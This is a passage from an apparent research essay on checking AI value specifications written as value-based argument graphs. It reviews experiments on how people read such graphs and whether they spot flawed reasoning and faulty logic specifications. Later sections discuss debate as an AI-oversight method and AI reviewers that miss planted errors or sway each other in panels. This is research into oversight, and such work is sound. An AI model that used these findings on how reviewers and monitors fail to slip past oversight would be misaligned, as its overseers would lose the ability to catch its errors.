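People can benefit from a written specification without reading 3.6 million rankings, because software can check them and report whether a verdict depends on the ranking and, if so, which change would reverse it. This seems to be the best reply to the worry about size. A learned reward model has no list of values to reorder, so a reviewer can't ask whether reordering them would change the verdict.

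Small changes to the order of values are quick to test, since ten values allow only 45 swaps of two and each swap needs one short calculation. In the city example, if the order is traffic, sustainability, economics, swapping the last two gets s₁ accepted. If the order is sustainability, economics, traffic, swapping neighbours leaves s₁ rejected, but swapping the first and last gets it accepted. A program that tried only neighbouring values would wrongly make the rejection of s₁ look secure. Even if none of the 45 swaps changes a verdict, a more thorough reordering might, so the report should state which changes the program tried.

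The same approach works for labels and attacks. In the correct insulin graph with property ranked first, a program can change each label in turn from life to property or the reverse. Changing the label on C or D reverses the verdict on whether the diabetic may take the insulin, but changing the one on A or B has no effect. A reviewer with time to check only two labels would therefore know to check those on C and D.

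Now suppose the designer left out C's attack on B. The program can try adding each of the ten attacks absent from the faulty graph. When property is ranked first, only the attack from C to B gets A accepted. The reviewer, who could easily have overlooked the omission, can now consider the specific question of whether C should attack B.

Software can also check whether facts that are still missing could change a verdict. The Dutch police's argumentation system for fraud reports, which Daphne Odekerken and her co-authors worked on, makes this check because it has to work with incomplete information. In the insulin case, an official would need to find out whether the diabetic can replace what she took, but only if property ranks first, because her permission rests on C only under that ranking. Checking this by brute force also takes a lot of computation, because 20 unanswered yes/no questions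 have about a million combinations of answers.

There is a little evidence that practical cases may be easier than the worst-case results suggest. For the 2025 competition, Odekerken supplied a program that generates test cases inspired by a real-world application. Apostolakis and colleagues describe these cases as computationally simple for the competition's tasks, while another new set was designed to be hard. They add that the simple cases were originally meant for other kinds of question, so they may be harder when used as intended.

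All these checks work only on what the designer wrote down. They can find a cycle within a value or a verdict that depends on a single label, but they can't determine whether that label is right. A verdict that holds under every ranking may still be wrong. Coleman's version of the insulin case, which lacks D, passes the ranking test. A program could add an imaginary attacker to C and report that, if property ranks first, a successful attack there would remove the diabetic's permission. A reviewer would then know where to look for a missing argument, but someone would still have to think of the diabetic who is too poor to replace what she took.

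## Do people read argument graphs as the formalism does?

A program can show a reviewer that a verdict depends on a certain label, but she can only judge the label if she understands what it does. Suppose a court's system contains two arguments: A (evidence), that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he committed the crime, and B (legality), which attacks A, that investigators obtained the evidence illegally, so the court may not use it to convict him. A reviewer who ranks evidence above legality sees that B's attack fails and may conclude that B has lost. Under the definitions of a VAF, B stays in the accepted set because nothing attacks it. If the system then scored a conviction by counting accepted arguments on each side, as AJAR's judges do, the score would be ½ instead of the 1 she expected, and she would have approved a specification that does something she doesn't want.

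*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments on whether people's judgments of arguments match the results of a VAF. The participants were Argentinian students with no background in logic or argumentation theory. They read the arguments as text, without a diagram, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would read one.

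### Who wins the insulin case?

In the first experiment, 64 students read the insulin story and arguments A to D. They said which values each argument promotes, how they ranked life and property, which arguments were incompatible, which would defeat which, and which won the debate.

The most popular answer, chosen by 31% of respondents, was both A (the diabetic may take the insulin) and C (she may take it if she replaces it). Another 23% chose C alone, and 11% chose A alone. Only about 1% accepted D, the argument that she need not replace the insulin if she is too poor, even though D is accepted in Bench-Capon's graph under every ranking of the values.

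The researchers suspected that students had other arguments in mind, so in the second experiment they asked 62 students to write down any important argument that was missing. Nineteen wrote something, and 11 of them objected to D or insisted that the diabetic replace the insulin. One pointed out that the owner might run out too, so failing to replace it would endanger another person's life.

Adding this objection to the graph as an argument E, which is labelled "life" and attacks D, changes which arguments are accepted. E defeats D under every ranking because both promote life. C is then accepted and defeats B, so A is accepted too. The accepted set is {A, C, E} whichever value comes first, and even if the values aren't ranked. Of the original four arguments, it contains only A and C, the two that the largest group of students chose in the first experiment. We can't tell whether those students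 had E in mind, but their answer fits the formalism once the graph includes it.

### Do people follow the values or the attacks?

The researchers also tried to predict which arguments each student would accept. They built a VAF from the student's answers and compared it with two simpler methods. One used only the defeats the student reported. The other ignored attacks and assumed students accept whatever promotes the value they prefer.

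| Basis of the prediction | First experiment (insulin) | Second experiment (insulin) | Third experiment (illegal evidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAF | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Defeats only | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Values only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The paper concludes that people accept arguments according to how important they consider the values, regardless of attacks. The third experiment supports this, since only the predictions based on values alone were better than chance. The first experiment found little difference between the methods, and in the second the VAF predicted better than values alone. The researchers suggest that this was because the second experiment asked students to rate each value from 1 to 10, where they had previously compared the two directly, and the ratings may have given a less accurate picture of their preferences.

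None of the methods did very well on the insulin case. According to the reported acceptance rates, a prediction that every student would accept A and C and reject B and D would have been right about 75% of the time in the first experiment and 74% in the second. That rule was chosen with the results known, but it beats every method in the table and uses no information about individual students. The methods therefore explain little about why one student's judgement differs from another's.

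### An attack that fails but leaves a conflict

In the third experiment, researchers gave 56 students the court case from the start of this section, chosen because the attack clearly runs one way. Seventy percent of the students said that B attacks A, while 18% said that A attacks B. Most also linked A to evidence (84%) and B to legality (71%).

A VAF accepts B whichever value is ranked first, but 45% of the students chose A alone, 27% chose B alone and 14% chose both. Nine students matched the arguments to the expected values and ranked evidence above legality. The VAF predicts that these students would choose both A and B, but eight chose A alone and only one chose both.

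The researchers had expected this. They hypothesized that a preference for A's value stops B from defeating A but doesn't end the conflict, so people still reject B. They report that the hypothesis succeeded for 85% of the 27 students who could test it, against 22% for the VAF. This comparison is too generous, because it counts a success whenever a student accepted at most one argument, whichever it was. As first stated, the hypothesis predicts exactly which argument each student should accept, and that prediction was right for 13 of the 27 (48%), still more than twice the VAF's score.

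The wording of the question may explain part of the mismatch. The students had to say which argument they would accept "as the winner", but an accepted argument in a VAF is a consideration that still counts. Someone who thinks the illegal search matters but is outweighed could sensibly name only A as the winner. A display that marked B as "outweighed, but still counted" might prevent the misunderstanding.

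In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two versions of a trial whose graphs had the same shape and expected labels. In one version, the first piece of evidence suggests that X is innocent, a second shows that he is guilty, and a final argument attacks the second piece as illegally obtained. The other version swaps guilt and innocence. The final argument has no attackers, so a VAF accepts it under every ranking, but only 39% of students accepted it in the first version and 38% in the second. Among those who ranked evidence above legality, about two thirds did not accept it. No student chose exactly the set that the VAF predicted.

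About 20% of the students, only 15 people, changed the relative importance of evidence and legality between the two versions, mostly from a tie to a preference or the reverse. These changes tended to favour the accused, but the differences in which arguments students accepted were not statistically significant. The paper links the pattern to a known bias towards leniency. But many people think that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If students changed their rankings for that reason, the rankings were consistent and the graph was missing a value.

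### Two amended models

Because some students linked C to both life and property (31% in the first experiment), the paper proposes two ways of changing VAFs.

In a multi-value-based argumentation framework (MVAF), each argument can have several values. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument promotes some value that ranks above every value of the attacker. The quantitative version (QMVAF) replaces the ranking with numbers:

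strength(X) = sum over all values v of [degree to which X promotes v × importance of v].

An attack then succeeds unless the attacked argument is stronger than the attacker.

The two models can accept different arguments for the same person's views. Suppose a student rates the importance of life at 9 and property at 6, and thinks that C fully promotes both. In the QMVAF, A and D have strength 9, B has 6 and C has 15. D's attack on C fails, C defeats B, and the accepted set is {A, C, D}. In the MVAF, D defeats C because neither of C's values ranks above life, so B is accepted. B's attack on A still fails, and the accepted set is {A, B, D}.

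Neither amendment improved the predictions. Both predicted correctly 67.7% of the time in the second experiment, slightly less often than the VAF, although the researchers tested the VAF only on the 45 students who gave each argument at most one value. The QMVAF also brings back the problem with AJAR's counting of arguments. If a designer split "life" into "survival" and "health" and gave each an importance of 9, an argument that promoted both would become twice as strong.

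### Does a defended argument fully recover?

Earlier experiments tested reinstatement, a more basic part of the formalism. In Dung's model, an argument defeated by an attacker becomes acceptable again when another argument defeats that attacker.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether defending an attacked argument restores people's confidence in its conclusion. They recruited 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. In one problem, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The attacking argument is that the battery is working because someone changed it today, and the defence is that nobody changed it today because the garage was closed. Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly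 false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six such problems, average confidence started at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after the attack and recovered only partly, to 5.2, after the defence.

A check that Rahwan and colleagues ran on 18 other people makes this less surprising. The defence lowered confidence in the attacker's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". People still thought the attacker's conclusion might be true, so they had reason to remain less sure of the argument it attacked. A framework in which every argument is either accepted or rejected cannot represent this partial doubt.

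A second study, with 47 people, compared ordinary reinstatement with a case where two defenders contradict each other, such as "Cody is not a bird because he is a rabbit" and "Cody is not a bird because he is a cat." The two defenders restored confidence in the defended argument as much as a single one did. The preferred semantics accepts that argument, since it stands whichever defender is right, but the grounded semantics accepts nothing. Someone who reasoned like these participants would therefore expect the argument to be accepted, but a system using the grounded semantics would not accept it.

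In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the basic test online. They recruited 390 people for three experiments. In the replication, which 103 people finished, average confidence was 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after the defence. The other two experiments tested the idea that hearing one objection makes people think of others. Showing all three arguments at once did not raise the final rating, which was 5.12. Telling people the general rules first, such as that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed, raised confidence before the attack and after the defence, but it was still lower after the defence than before the attack.

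Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think some participants may have had a different graph in mind. "Someone changed the battery today" and "nobody changed it today" contradict each other, so a reader could reasonably think each attacks the other. The attacker is then in one preferred extension and the defended argument in the other. Lower confidence in the defended argument would be consistent with Dung's theory applied to the reader's own graph.

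The same problem makes other results hard to interpret. According to the literature review in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, Rosenfeld and Kraus found that a significant share of people accepted arguments that attack each other, partly because some wanted to appear impartial. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that Rosenfeld and Kraus drew some attacks in one direction when they could run both ways, such as the attack between "we should buy an SUV" and "we can't afford an SUV".

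The same review describes an experiment in which Cerutti and co-authors found that people mostly agreed with the formal theory, but departed from it when they seemed to draw on their own knowledge of the subject. Polberg and Hunter also stress that people are uncertain about both the arguments and the structure of the graph.

Cramer and Guillaume used a fictional scenario and larger graphs of three to eight arguments, and showed participants both the text and a drawing. The best predictors of participants' judgements were the grounded semantics and CF2, a semantics designed to handle rings with an odd number of arguments. Some participants used a simpler strategy that matched the grounded semantics very well. When three arguments form a ring, each attacking the next, the grounded semantics accepts none of them, whereas CF2 allows any one of them to be accepted. Two careful readers could therefore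 agree on which arguments attack which and still disagree about which to accept.

### Does a drawing help?

For *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (2022), Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic gave 98 master's students in Belgrade a short tutorial and then 16 tasks with two to four arguments each. The students rated each argument from very weak to very strong. Fifty-seven saw the text with a drawing of the graph, and 41 saw only the text. The drawings brought students' ratings closer to all the formal principles tested.

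| What the principle requires | Text only | Text and drawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs of the same shape get the same ratings pattern | 25% | 64% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in a graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Adding unconnected arguments doesn't change the order of the others | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments without attackers rate above attacked ones | 47% | 73% |
| Arguments without attackers get the top rating | 39% | 57% |

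These are large improvements, but people can comply with the principles and still judge a specification badly. The last principle requires a top rating for any argument with no attackers in the graph, however poor the argument is. A reviewer should resist this, because the designer may have forgotten an attacker. A drawing that leads people to trust such arguments could make omissions harder to notice, though the study didn't test this.

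Some students also had trouble reading the graphs. When Vesic and colleagues asked students to choose which of three graphs matched a short text, only about 75% of the answers were right. A reviewer who can't match a graph to the arguments it represents is unlikely to notice an arrow pointing the wrong way.

A follow-up, the second study in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), partly replicated the benefit of drawings, but the benefit did not extend to two new principles, one of which was simple reinstatement. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and participants who had no drawing could also do better by making one themselves. Participants' difficulty with reinstatement suggested that ordinary ideas of what it means to defend an argument differ considerably from researchers' ideas. This matters for specifications because a wrong label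 on D can change the verdict on A only through the chain of attack and defence between them.

Researchers sometimes assume closer agreement than these results support. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) compared language models' rankings of arguments with those from a gradual semantics called QuAD. They justify this standard partly by citing the 2022 experiment as evidence that QuAD's principles "align closely with human judgments". But the models saw only the text of the debates, and students who saw only text rated unattacked arguments above attacked ones 47% of the time. A model that departs from QuAD may therefore agree with many people.

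### Is the reader wrong, or the specification?

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether findings about how people argue should change a theory of how they ought to argue. People are often bad at reasoning with probabilities, but this doesn't count against probability theory. Perhaps someone who rejects a VAF's result has also made a mistake that a tutorial or a better display could correct.

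This is convincing for anything that follows from the definitions. A reviewer who doesn't realise that D defeats C once they share a label has misread the graph, and she would probably agree if someone showed her the steps. It is less convincing when the dispute is over whether an outweighed objection should still count. Probability theory describes how beliefs ought to fit together regardless of what anyone would like to be true, whereas a value specification is supposed to capture what people want. If people understand how the graph led to a verdict and still reject the verdict on reflection, that is good evidence that the specification is wrong.

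The experiments probably contain both reading mistakes and errors in the graphs. Choosing the wrong drawing for a text is a reading mistake. Students' rejection of D looks more like an error in the graph, since they could name the consideration the graph lacked. When students reject B after its attack fails, they may have confused "accepted" with "winning", or they may believe that an outweighed objection should have no further influence.

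The VAF experiments cannot settle this because the researchers never showed students the graph's verdict and asked whether they endorsed it. A designer could do so before asking reviewers to approve a specification. In the court case, the designer could ask a reviewer what score a conviction will get, then show her that the score is ½ and explain that B still counts. If the reviewer accepts the score once she understands it, the designer needs to improve the display. If she still thinks B should not count, the designer needs to change how the system treats outweighed arguments.

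## Do people notice flawed reasoning in an explanation?

A reviewer who can read an argument graph and agrees that an outweighed argument still counts might not notice a wrong step in the system's reasons for a single decision. Researchers have tested whether people notice such errors in written reasoning, highlighted passages and debates. None of the experiments below used an argument graph, so they are better evidence about readers than about the format.

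### Planted flaws in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, from a public benchmark. They had an AI model write step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and checked that the reasoning was sound. They left some of these explanations alone and damaged the rest in one of three ways. In the insulin case, the damage might look like this:

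- **Omission:** the explanation says that the diabetic took someone else's insulin and that her life depended on it, then concludes that this was acceptable. It skips the step that life outranks property.
- **Contradiction:** it says that she may take the insulin only if she can replace it, that she can't replace it, and that she may take it.
- **Hallucination:** it says that the owner had told her to help herself, which nothing in the story supports.

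Each scenario appeared once with the benchmark's verdict and once with the opposite verdict. That made 800 items, and 800 American participants each judged one. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Verdict matched benchmark | Verdict opposed benchmark | Trust (1–7) |
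| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

Participants did not have to point to the error, so some who reported one may not have found the one the researchers planted. If 15.5% of participants would have reported an error in any explanation, the share who noticed the planted error is (p − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155), where p is the share who reported an error. That gives about 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

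The formula for the errors left after review, n(1 − dr), leaves out false alarms, but each one could lead someone to change a step that was correct.

The two middle columns show the effect of the verdict. Most readers disagreed with verdicts that opposed the benchmark, and they reported more errors of every kind in the explanations for those verdicts, including errors that didn't exist. The gap in error reports between contradictory and sound reasoning hardly changed, at 51 percentage points for matching verdicts and 55 for opposing ones. The gap between reasoning with omissions and sound reasoning was 27 points for matching verdicts and 21 for opposing ones. Disagreement seems to have made people more likely to report errors, but not much better at telling good reasoning from bad.

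This suggests that reviewers may miss some of the errors in the insulin graph. If the designer mislabels argument D, an audience that puts life first still gets the right verdict. A reviewer with those priorities would be checking an explanation whose conclusion she likes, and readers in that position missed almost half of the contradictions and more than two thirds of the omissions.

Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought some missing steps too obvious to mention. A reader who fills in an obvious step hasn't really missed anything, but another reader would fill in a skipped value ranking differently. Omissions were also the most common error in untampered explanations written by six AI models, according to an AI judge whose labels people spot-checked.

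A graph should help prevent some of these omissions, because a dispute tree that must show every failed attack has to include the step where life overrides property.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations from hedged ("might", "perhaps") through neutral to confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident, while their trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so fewer false alarms may account for part of the drop, but the effect was strongest for omissions. A designer who uses a language model to turn dispute trees into prose should probably give it fixed, neutral phrases.

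Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 against 3.23), while those who reported one rated their trust at 1.99. We can't tell from this whether spotting the flaw lowered their trust or distrustful people were more likely to report flaws.

### Explanations that point to evidence

Two experiments from 2020 tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. The question-answering systems they used are long out of date, but readers may still make the same mistakes as the participants did.

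*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) presents explanations with an explicit structure. For the question "who wrote the film Howl's Moving Castle?", a QED explanation picks out one sentence from a Wikipedia passage and links the film named in the question to its mention in that sentence. The last step is that "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki" implies that he wrote it. A reader can check each step separately, as she could check the attacks in a graph.

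The researchers divided 354 people into three groups and gave them a mixture of right and wrong answers to judge. The first group saw the passage with the answer highlighted, the second also saw the relevant sentence highlighted, and the third saw both highlights and the links. The first group spotted about 45% of the wrong answers, the second 47% and the third 50%. All three groups recognised more than 90% of the right answers. After adjusting for differences between raters and questions, however, Lamm and colleagues found that the links made people slightly worse at recognising right answers.

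So the structure helped only a little. Participants knew that the system was wrong about half the time and still accepted roughly 71% of its answers. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons in this way, so the test doesn't show whether a real system's explanations would be as clear.

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, found larger gains. They paid people a bonus for accepting right answers and deducted money from it for accepting wrong ones. People who heard only the answer made the right decision 57% of the time, and those who also heard the system's confidence did so 68% of the time. Adding a sentence from the source raised this to 76%, but adding a whole paragraph raised it to only 70%. People who saw the same paragraph on a screen, where they could reread it, did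 best, at 78%, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong answers.

An annotator sorted the cases that misled people, and between 60% and 65% of the errors involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. In one case, the system was asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents. It named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a passage that said he was a Portuguese priest but didn't mention adoptive parents. This omission resembles the ones that Park and colleagues planted, but it arose naturally.

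Another 30% to 35% of the errors involved evidence that shared words with the question. In one example, the system gave the answer that baseball's National League has 30 teams, citing a sentence that gives 30 as the total for two leagues with 15 teams each. Many people accepted this answer even though the explanation contained the correct one.

People were also poor judges of whether the explanations had helped. At least 80% of those who got an explanation or a confidence score called the responses helpful, compared with half of those who got only the answer. These ratings differed little between formats, even when accuracy did. A designer who asks reviewers whether a graph is helpful will therefore learn little about whether they can find its mistakes.

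A picture can even make a bad claim more convincing. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) showed people claims about American states, including the claim that few deaths in car crashes may lead to high maths scores. People disagreed less with unreasonable claims when they also saw a scatterplot, although a scatterplot shows only that two things vary together. A warning that correlation is not causation made people more cautious about reasonable claims. Neither effect appeared in a second experiment, where all the claims were reasonable. The drawings that help people follow an argument graph might also make a bad argument more convincing, but these experiments didn't test that.

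### Does it help to hear both sides?

Unlike most explanations, an argument graph includes the case against the verdict. The closest experiments are on debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner.

The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue, with supporting quotations, for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Other people then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy any further. A quarter of those surveyed afterwards said they had mistrusted the arguments.

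This experiment included no rebuttals of the opposing arguments, which might explain the failure. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a task closer to reviewing a system that usually works. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right for three of the four questions. Half the participants first read arguments the chatbot had written for both possible answers.

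Those who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Copying the chatbot's answers would have scored 75%. The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the chatbot's answer, and those who read them were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it matters more for specifications than the overall score does, because a reviewer's job is to find the few places where a mostly sound system is wrong.

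The most favourable result comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for its assigned answer, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

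This is a real improvement on the judges' initial accuracy, but they would have scored 50% by guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes worked better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy.

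One reason for the mixed record may be that debate helps people mainly by showing them both sides, and less by letting the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found this pattern with an AI judge. On hard questions the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%.

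These experiments suggest that a format helps when it gives readers something they lack, such as a passage they can check, an honest estimate of confidence, or an argument against an answer they were about to accept. In the reading-comprehension experiments, people already had the quotations, and the arguments mostly offered interpretations of them. This explanation for the differing results is a guess, because the experiments also varied in subject, time pressure and the quality of the arguments.

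If the guess is right, an argument graph should be good at giving reviewers the case against a verdict, but it will often be worse at giving them something to check. A graph of medical arguments can cite the clinical guideline behind each one, as ArgEval does, but no passage settles whether life outranks property. Reviewers have to rely on their own judgement for that, and in the moral scenarios people's judgement was easily swayed by whether they liked the verdict.

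### Could AI reviewers fill the gap?

A designer could ask an AI model to check the reasoning before any person sees it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this on 133 published papers in AI and language processing. They treated each paper as a small graph in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings, then used a language model to break one of the links. For example, a claim to outperform certain earlier methods became a claim to outperform all existing models. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as to spelling and layout.

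Twelve automatic reviewers assessed the papers. Broken logic did not affect any of them significantly more than harmless changes did, whether in the score, the share of positive comments or how much the review discussed soundness. The test could have detected an effect, because it did so for a simulated reviewer that mentioned every planted flaw. But the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might also miss one altered claim in a long paper. The models are also old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

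Newer models did better on the short moral explanations. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions.

| What the instructions asked for | False alarms | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
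| Any of the three types of error, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, with a special check for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the same general question as the human participants, the AI reviewer was no better than they were at finding omissions. Giving it definitions made it far better without increasing false alarms. This result may somewhat overstate the reviewer's ability, because an AI judge had screened the planted flaws and the researchers redid any the judge couldn't confirm. The researchers also never gave the definitions to people, who might have improved as well.

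Park and colleagues see a circularity here, since the operator has to suspect a type of error before the AI can find it reliably. This seems manageable for missing premises, because anyone reviewing a specification can expect some and put them on the checklist every time. The drawback is the false alarms in the last row, where the AI reviewer objected to half of the sound explanations. Someone would have to go through the objections and recognise which were mistaken.

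Running several AI reviewers may help if they are different models. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate after the researchers told some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges that started from the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges that started from the false belief switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. If a designer asks seven copies of the same model to agree on whether an argument is missing, the others could therefore persuade the one that noticed to drop its objection.

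## Do people find errors in specifications and models they can read in full?

A reviewer who overlooks a bad step in one explanation might do better with the whole specification and time to study it. Engineers have long used formal logic to specify what a program or robot must do, and several research groups have tested how well people can check these specifications. None of the tests used an argument graph, so how well their results apply to argument graphs depends on how similar the reader's task would be.

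### The robot that stays at the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must be true at which times. F[0,20](p) means that p holds at some step from 0 to 20, and G[0,20](p) means that p holds at every one of those steps. The specifications governed a blue robot that played capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robot had to avoid the red players, reach the flag and bring it home. It could follow any plan that satisfied its specification, so a specification was valid only if every plan it allowed would win.

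In an invented example, the robot starts at home and has 20 steps:

F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home) ∧ G[0,20](more than one square from red)

A robot that walks safely to the flag and stays there also satisfies this specification, because it was at home at step 0. The designer should have replaced the first two conditions with F[0,10](at flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)), which requires the robot to be home after it reaches the flag. To find the error, a reader has to look for a plan that satisfies the faulty specification but loses. If she only looks for a plan that wins, she will find one and approve the specification.

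Each participant judged 30 cases and chose between "valid", "invalid because no plan satisfies it" and "invalid because some plans lose". They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned toward approval. They judged most valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that let the robot lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Overall accuracy can hide how much this bias matters. If 5 of the 100 entries in a specification are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right about 95% of the entries but detects none of the errors.

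The researchers showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28), but the thirteen participants who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If that holds for experts in general, an operator can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which entries to check again.

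Readers of an argument graph would avoid some of this difficulty. Participants had to imagine every plan that a specification allowed, whereas a program can compute what a VAF accepts for a given ranking and set of facts. But reviewers of a value specification may disagree about whether something is an error at all, while capture the flag has a definite winner.

But the habit of looking for a case that works could do just as much harm. Coleman's version of the insulin case, which lacks D, gives a sensible answer for anyone who can afford to replace the insulin they took. A reviewer who pictures such a person will approve the graph. To find the omission, she has to look for someone for whom it gives a bad answer.

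Siu and colleagues also searched for papers claiming that people can interpret temporal logic, and found 25 from 2012 to 2022. Three cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none tested its specifications on anyone except its authors. The search covered one database and one family of logics. Research on argument graphs is slightly stronger, since it includes experiments on how readers understand the graphs.

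### Does it help to work through examples?

 

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, used a similar game in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* and tried to improve people's judgement by making them draw plans for the robot. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid". One group answered without drawing plans. The other two had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

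The group that answered without drawing plans scored 62%, while the groups that drew plans scored 66% without the software check and 67% with it. All three did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant, even though drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent. Without the software check, 34% of the plans violated the specification.

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur, since people's accuracy no longer depended significantly on whether a specification was valid. A study of this size could have missed a moderate bias, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers always have a strong one.

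The exercise also required anyone inclined to approve a specification to produce three successes, but not to look for a failure. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. They understood the specification well enough to follow it, but examples of success couldn't show that failure was impossible.

### Misreadings that trained people share

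A reviewer can judge a rule only if she knows what its words mean. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misunderstandings of linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that describes sequences of states without clock times. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

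They surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Several mistakes kept coming back, as in these examples about coloured lights:

| Formula | What it means | What some people thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red until Blue | Blue comes on at some point, and Red is on until then | Blue may never come on, or Red must go off when Blue comes on |
| If Red, then Red three states later | This applies only to the first state | It applies whenever Red is on |
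| Eventually, Red is on and is off in every later state | Red comes on and at some point goes off for good | Red is on in exactly one state |

The last mistake is easy to make because the formula sounds right in English, but Red could flash on and off ten times before it stays off. Both students and experienced researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

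People made more mistakes when they wrote formulas than when they read them. When translating LTL into English, students got 23% wrong in one survey and 24% in a later one, and researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into LTL, both groups of students got 47% wrong and researchers got 28% wrong. *Right or Wrong* (2024) studied novices writing software models and found that only 37% of submissions were correct in the type of logic that novices handled best.

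Reading a formula is probably easier than writing one because the formula already contains things that English leaves out. One question asked people to translate "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row", which doesn't contain the word "always", though the formula needs it. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. The reading scores may also overstate how well people understood the formulas, because someone can translate "Red until Blue" into the same words in English without knowing whether Blue ever has to come on.

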